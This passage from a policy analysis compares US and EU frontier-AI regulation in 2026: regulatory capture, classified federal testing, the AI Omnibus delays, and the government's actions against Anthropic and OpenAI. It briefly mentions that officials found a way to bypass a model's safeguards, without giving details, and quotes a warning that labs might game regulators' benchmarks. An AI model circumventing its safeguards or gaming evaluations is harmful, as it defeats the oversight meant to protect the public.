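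The private briefings are the clearest evidence, but Amazon also had access to a Cabinet member. By mid-June 2026, it had taken concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and stood to lose if the government restricted Anthropic's products, though the complaint might look like an attack on a rival because Amazon also makes competing models. A small developer with the same concerns would probably not have reached Bessent.

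The framework's exemption for open models favoured Nvidia, which sells chips for running such models. Nvidia also had access to officials, as Huang met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the week before the framework was presented. This is grounds for suspicion, but it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because the administration had been promoting open models since at least the Action Plan of July 2025 and might have exempted them anyway.

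The shorter review period in the June order is a better candidate for regulatory capture, because companies that wanted to avoid stricter measures had been in contact with officials. But a 90-day review might not have served the public better, since the extra time would also have delayed defenders' access to a model that finds software flaws.

Discretion has an advantage here too, because officials can ignore companies as easily as they can favour them. Anthropic was among the first to hear about the order, yet the government forced its models offline in June. The White House also told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic's access did not prevent the controls, though it may have helped the company end them in 18 days.

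People outside the companies also have access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in May more than 60 Trump allies, including Steve Bannon, urged him to test and approve powerful models before release. The administration did not make approval mandatory, but it moved a little towards their position by setting up voluntary testing.

The AI Office in Brussels also has case-by-case discretion. It holds private compliance dialogues with developers and decides whether their risk tiers are acceptable, so a company with a large Brussels staff has an advantage there too. But an excluded company can at least read the Act, the Code and the guidelines. Present evidence supports the worry about access in Washington, where even the procedure is secret, more strongly than the worry that Europe's detailed rules protect the largest developers.

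### What could limit industry influence

Publication is the easiest safeguard against regulatory capture. Members of the European Parliament could object to the Code's weaker treatment of fundamental rights because its drafts were public. Americans cannot make a similar objection to the federal framework. The Commission also publishes its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, which at least shows who had the chance to influence them.

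**Independent experts** can check what companies tell officials. Michael Horowitz, quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government*, said that frontier laboratories have good reasons to raise alarms but also profit from advertising how capable their models are, so the government needs to be able to evaluate the models itself. Wei and colleagues likewise recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, and research funding that does not come from AI companies. An academic whose laboratory relies on a developer's money or computing power may hesitate to criticise that developer. The experts who led the drafting of the Code did not work for the companies it covers, but the AI Office may struggle to find enough independent experts whenever it needs to evaluate a model.

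Outside evaluators have a similar problem when the developer pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the ratings were far too generous. If an auditor's only clients are five frontier developers paying equal fees, a harsh report on one of them could cost it a fifth of its income.

The September accord does not resolve this problem. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assessments, asks who will audit the auditors. She has a commercial interest in accreditation rules that her firm already meets, but the question is a good one. According to Stan, Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, is a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord. Each company should also aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January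 2027. Board members can demand changes that an auditor cannot, but they have a duty to shareholders, not to the public.

Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Self-regulation can move faster than Congress, and the people who run it understand the technology. However, Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them. The accord would be a stronger check if a public body assigned the auditors and the companies paid into a common fund, because auditors would then not risk losing a client. The public body would still need protection from lobbying, but journalists and legislators could watch one institution more easily than six private contracts.

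## How well developers can predict what is required of them

Most developers have to work out their obligations from what officials publish, because few can ask a Cabinet member what the government is planning. A company planning a new model needs to know whether the rules cover the model, what they require, when they start, who decides whether the company has complied, and how long the rules will last.

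### Whether the rules cover a model

A developer can usually tell before training starts whether its model will cross the compute thresholds set by the EU, California and New York. For example, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text would take about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The EU would presume that this model has systemic risk, but the California and New York laws would not cover it unless later training took it past 10^26 FLOP.

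Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, describes the term as a label whose meaning changes over time, but which these laws tie to compute. A fixed compute threshold lets developers predict whether a model is covered, even after the threshold has stopped being sensible. In the EU, the remaining doubts are about exceptions. A developer cannot be sure that the Commission will agree that its model falls short of the frontier, or that the research exemption covers a model it uses only internally.

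Developers get much less notice under the federal test. The benchmark is classified, and Axios reports that agencies will share the threshold with developers only "as appropriate". A developer can ask the NSA about a model it is still building, but officials have encouraged companies to submit models that are close to release. By then, Firm A would have spent about $420 million renting chips. An answer at that point would help Firm A plan the launch but would come too late to change the budget or the design.

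Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep their tests classified but publish a rough screen based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. A screen based only on compute would miss a small model that was unusually good at hacking, so officials would also need a public measure of capability.

Companies that work with open models know that the federal framework leaves these models out, but some cannot tell whether they could submit one anyway, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed.

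### What the rules require

The EU's rules for frontier models are precise about paperwork but vague about risk. A developer that follows the Code of Practice knows that its model report is due by release and that it must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. It doesn't know whether the AI Office will accept its risk tiers. Regulators and courts usually settle such questions in published decisions, but the AI Office prefers confidential compliance dialogues, so only the developer taking part learns what the office expects.

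The state laws are easier to predict because developers mostly write their own standards. California, for example, can penalize a large developer for breaking the framework it published. So far a developer can comply with all three states' laws by meeting the strictest version of each duty.

Federal law requires no safety review before a frontier model's release, but OpenAI did not decide the launch of GPT-5.6 entirely on its own. In late June 2026, two White House offices asked it to limit the rollout while the administration built its testing framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI complied but told officials that this was not its preferred long-term arrangement. CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts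 in Washington to answer questions.

When the wider release went ahead in July, a White House official denied that the government had approved it, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted." The statement matched the text of Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed about three weeks before the request. But a developer that relied on that text to plan its launch would not have anticipated the request.

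### The AI Omnibus and the EU's moving deadlines

The EU's main supposed advantage is that it sets dates years ahead. Under the AI Act, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, were originally to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later.

Companies expected that they could meet these rules by following technical standards, and some needed an approved outside body to certify their products. Both the standards and the national authorities that approve those bodies were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, acknowledges in its preamble that the delays made compliance a heavier burden than legislators had expected.

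The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Under its first version, the high-risk rules would have started once the Commission confirmed that companies had adequate tools for complying, and no later than December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, which companies can plan around more easily. But the standards may not be ready by those dates. The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that many are still in development.

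Negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus*, a guide for IT teams. The EU signed the law on 8 July and published it on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline. It took effect on 27 July.

| | Old start date | New start date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
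| Duties for GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | None |
| Commission's power to enforce GPAI duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | None |

To meet the old deadline, a firm that sells software for sorting job applications and needs six months to comply would have had to start by early February 2026, when the Omnibus was only a proposal. If it started then, it spent money more than a year before it needed to. If it waited, it avoided that early spending, but it would have missed the deadline if the negotiations had failed. The May agreement came only 87 days before the old deadline.

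The delay therefore rewarded companies that did not take the law's deadline seriously. Some will probably count on another delay as December 2027 approaches, particularly if the standards are late again. The EU could discourage this by announcing well in advance what companies should do if a standard is missing.

Frontier developers fared much better. Steptoe confirms that the Omnibus does not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose AI models, so providers of these models got the dates legislators set in 2024.

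The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems for making child sexual abuse material and realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Abreu Advogados, a Portuguese law firm, dates the start of these bans to 2 December 2026, just over four months after publication. This gave companies that make image generators a preparation period shorter than the extension for companies that make hiring tools.

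### Who decides

The AI Office's judgments may be hard to predict, but a frontier developer in the EU knows that it will deal with that one regulator under a published procedure and that it can challenge the Commission's decisions before the Court of Justice.

In the US in 2026, the director of the NSA decided which models counted as covered, Commerce Department officials restricted Anthropic's models, and the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to slow a launch. The Pentagon took action against Anthropic under procurement law. These officials used different legal powers, or none, and a company that satisfied some of them could still face action from others. Anthropic worked with the government for weeks to test the safeguards of its Fable model before launch, but the Commerce Department still restricted the model days after the launch.

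The FRONTIER Act would partly fix this by allowing only one process for restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

### Action against single companies

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company understood from conversations that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find them too.

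Anthropic has an interest in this version of events, and officials may have known more than they told the company. But other developers needed to know how serious a weakness must be before the government acts, and they could not learn that from the letter or how the episode ended. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), but he did not say what that meant in technical terms.

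The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which let the Pentagon exclude its products. He relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the decision under each one in a different court.

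Courts reached opposite results on the two designations. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that one was unlawful retaliation against a critic of the government. She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other by two votes to one. Lin's ruling remained in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

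The appeals court had to decide what counts as a supply-chain risk under the 2018 statute, which covers the danger that someone might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile states and other bad actors. The majority decided that "manipulate" could mean to control something skilfully, so the company's motives did not matter. On that reading, a supplier can be a risk for openly enforcing limits on how customers use its product. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deception and subversion. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for every technology firm that sells to the military.

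The Pentagon can reasonably argue that any customer is free to prefer a supplier with fewer conditions, and the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations. Still, few developers would have guessed from the statute that openly disagreeing over terms of use could lead to this designation. The administration did not publish a general policy until 5 June, three months after the designation. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, a national security memorandum now requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or secretly alter an AI system that the military depends on. Developers can at least read that policy before they bid for a contract.

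Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The law on this point was still unsettled nine months after Hegseth's decision.

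Customers also face some of this uncertainty. Governments allied with the US had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems when Anthropic had to cut them off. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister, concluded that a country dependent on foreign technology could lose access to it overnight.

### How long the rules last

US federal policy on frontier AI has changed direction repeatedly because most of it rests on executive decisions, which need no vote in Congress.

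| Date | Federal action | Effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Compulsory reports on the largest training runs |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes it | No compulsory reports |
| May 2026 | Trump shelves a draft order on testing | Unclear |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary testing, no licensing |
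| 12 June 2026 | Commerce Department restricts Mythos and Fable | Anthropic needs licences for foreign users |
| Late June 2026 | White House asks OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | OpenAI staggers the release |
| 30 June 2026 | Commerce Department ends the controls on Anthropic | Anthropic no longer needs the licences |
| 4 August 2026 | Officials present the testing framework to selected companies | Voluntary testing on unpublished terms |
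| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Promises of internal controls and audits |

Some of these changes partly undid earlier ones. Just Security points out that the red-teaming reports required by the order Trump revoked in 2025 could have revealed the kinds of risk that alarmed the administration after Mythos. Trump shelved the May draft because of worries about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Within weeks he signed an order on the same subject, which the next president could revoke in a day.

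State laws last longer but have not been stable either. New York's legislators rewrote the RAISE Act within months of its signing. Congress could also replace all three state laws, or the Justice Department could persuade a court to block one.

The AI Act is harder to change because Parliament and the member states must agree on any amendment. The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to publication, even though legislators treated it as urgent. But the Commission can update several parts of the Act without a new law by adopting **delegated acts**, which are binding rules within limits set by the original law. Parliament and the Council of member states normally have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

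The Commission can use a delegated act to change the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, the documents that GPAI providers must keep, or the list of high-risk uses. If it raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, Firm B's model would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements for products where they overlap with a sector's own safety law and that law already protects people equally well.

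Other parts are even easier to revise. The Commission can rewrite its guidelines, and the AI Office can encourage companies to update the Code of Practice as technical standards appear. The Commission must also review the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year. But the core duties in Article 55, the maximum fines and the start dates can change only through a new law, so developers can treat those as fairly stable and expect the details to change.

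### What uncertainty costs

Uncertain rules can make companies delay investments, including some that they would make under either strict or lenient rules. Suppose a project costs $100 million, which the company cannot recover, and will earn $130 million if the rules turn out to be lenient or $80 million if they are strict. If both outcomes are equally likely, investing now brings an expected profit of $5 million. If the company waits until the rules are clear, it will invest only if they are lenient, which gives it an even chance of making $30 million. Its expected profit is then $15 million, before accounting for the delay, so it waits.

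Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion found evidence of this behaviour in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (2016). They used an index of uncertainty about American economic policy, based partly on counts of newspaper articles on the subject. Companies invested less when the index was high, especially if their investments were harder to reverse or they relied more on government spending. That fits the theory, but the index covers taxes, budgets and trade as well as regulation, and it tends to rise in recessions, when companies would cut investment anyway. The study cannot show how much an unpublished testing framework reduces spending on AI.

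The theory also fits frontier developers less well than most companies, because they race one another. If waiting let a rival cut the company's earnings in the lenient case from $130 million to $105 million, waiting would be worth only $2.5 million, and the company should invest at once. Uncertainty is therefore more likely to change where and when the leading developers release a model than whether they build it. A start-up that builds products on someone else's model has more reason to wait.

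Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) studied US approval of high-risk medical devices, where the first company to submit a new type of device faces a regulator that has never assessed one before. These first companies spent 34%, or about 7.2 months, longer in the approval process than the companies that followed them. Stern estimated that such a delay costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a device to market. Small companies were less likely to go first, as one would expect if the delay was harder for them to afford.

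The study found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but fell considerably once the regulator published objective guidance on what it wanted to see. The regulator could therefore remove much of the delay without lowering its requirements.

Frontier developers do not need the AI Office's approval, so they will not face the same delay. But the first developers to negotiate their risk tiers with the office will do some of the same work as Stern's pioneers, and later ones will benefit from it only if the office publishes its decisions. Publishing the terms of Washington's testing framework could help later developers in a similar way. If Stern's result carries over, publication would help smaller developers most.

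There is little direct evidence on AI. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the June interventions "hugely bearish" for investors, who might value a laboratory less if officials could delay its best products. He made this prediction within weeks of the events. GovAI found that developers held products back from Europe, mainly because of data protection law. This is firmer evidence that unclear rules can delay a release, but it concerns older laws.

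### What developers say they want

Developers in both the US and Europe ask for clear rules. Anthropic accepted in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be set by statute and to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation and that it was "hard to build when there's a moving target". In Europe, Meta cited legal uncertainty as one reason for refusing to sign the Code of Practice.

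These statements are partly sincere, but a company that asks for clarity usually also hopes for a rule it likes. The two-year pause that the European companies requested would have made the law less predictable, since legislators would have changed the dates after some firms had already prepared. Clear tests can also be easier to cheat. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios that laboratories might try to game any benchmark that regulators relied on.

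The same complaint is more telling when it comes from people who usually oppose regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Fortune that the Trump administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. He objected more to decisions made behind closed doors than to the amount of regulation.

### Stability and fast change

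Stable rules can go out of date, and the EU has not yet updated its 10^25 FLOP threshold. The US government reacted much faster to a new danger. Less than two months after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos, Trump signed an order that lets defenders use such models before the public does. The AI Act has no similar arrangement, and the EU would probably need a new law to require one.

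Officials can often make rules both predictable and flexible by changing the details through a stable procedure. A developer can adapt to a new threshold if it knows who may change it, on what grounds and with how much notice. The EU's delegated acts mostly meet these conditions, although a three-month objection period is long in a field where developers release several models a year. The Commission can act on an individual model sooner, by designating it as posing a systemic risk or ordering corrective measures under Article 93.

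Emergencies are harder, because weeks of notice would leave a dangerous model available to attackers. A government that needs to act within hours can still publish the grounds for an emergency order in advance, tell the company in writing what has gone wrong, and set a date when the order lapses unless officials defend it. With these steps, the Commerce Department could still have restricted Fable on 12 June, but Anthropic could have tried to fix a specific fault over the weekend, and other developers could have checked their own models for the same one.
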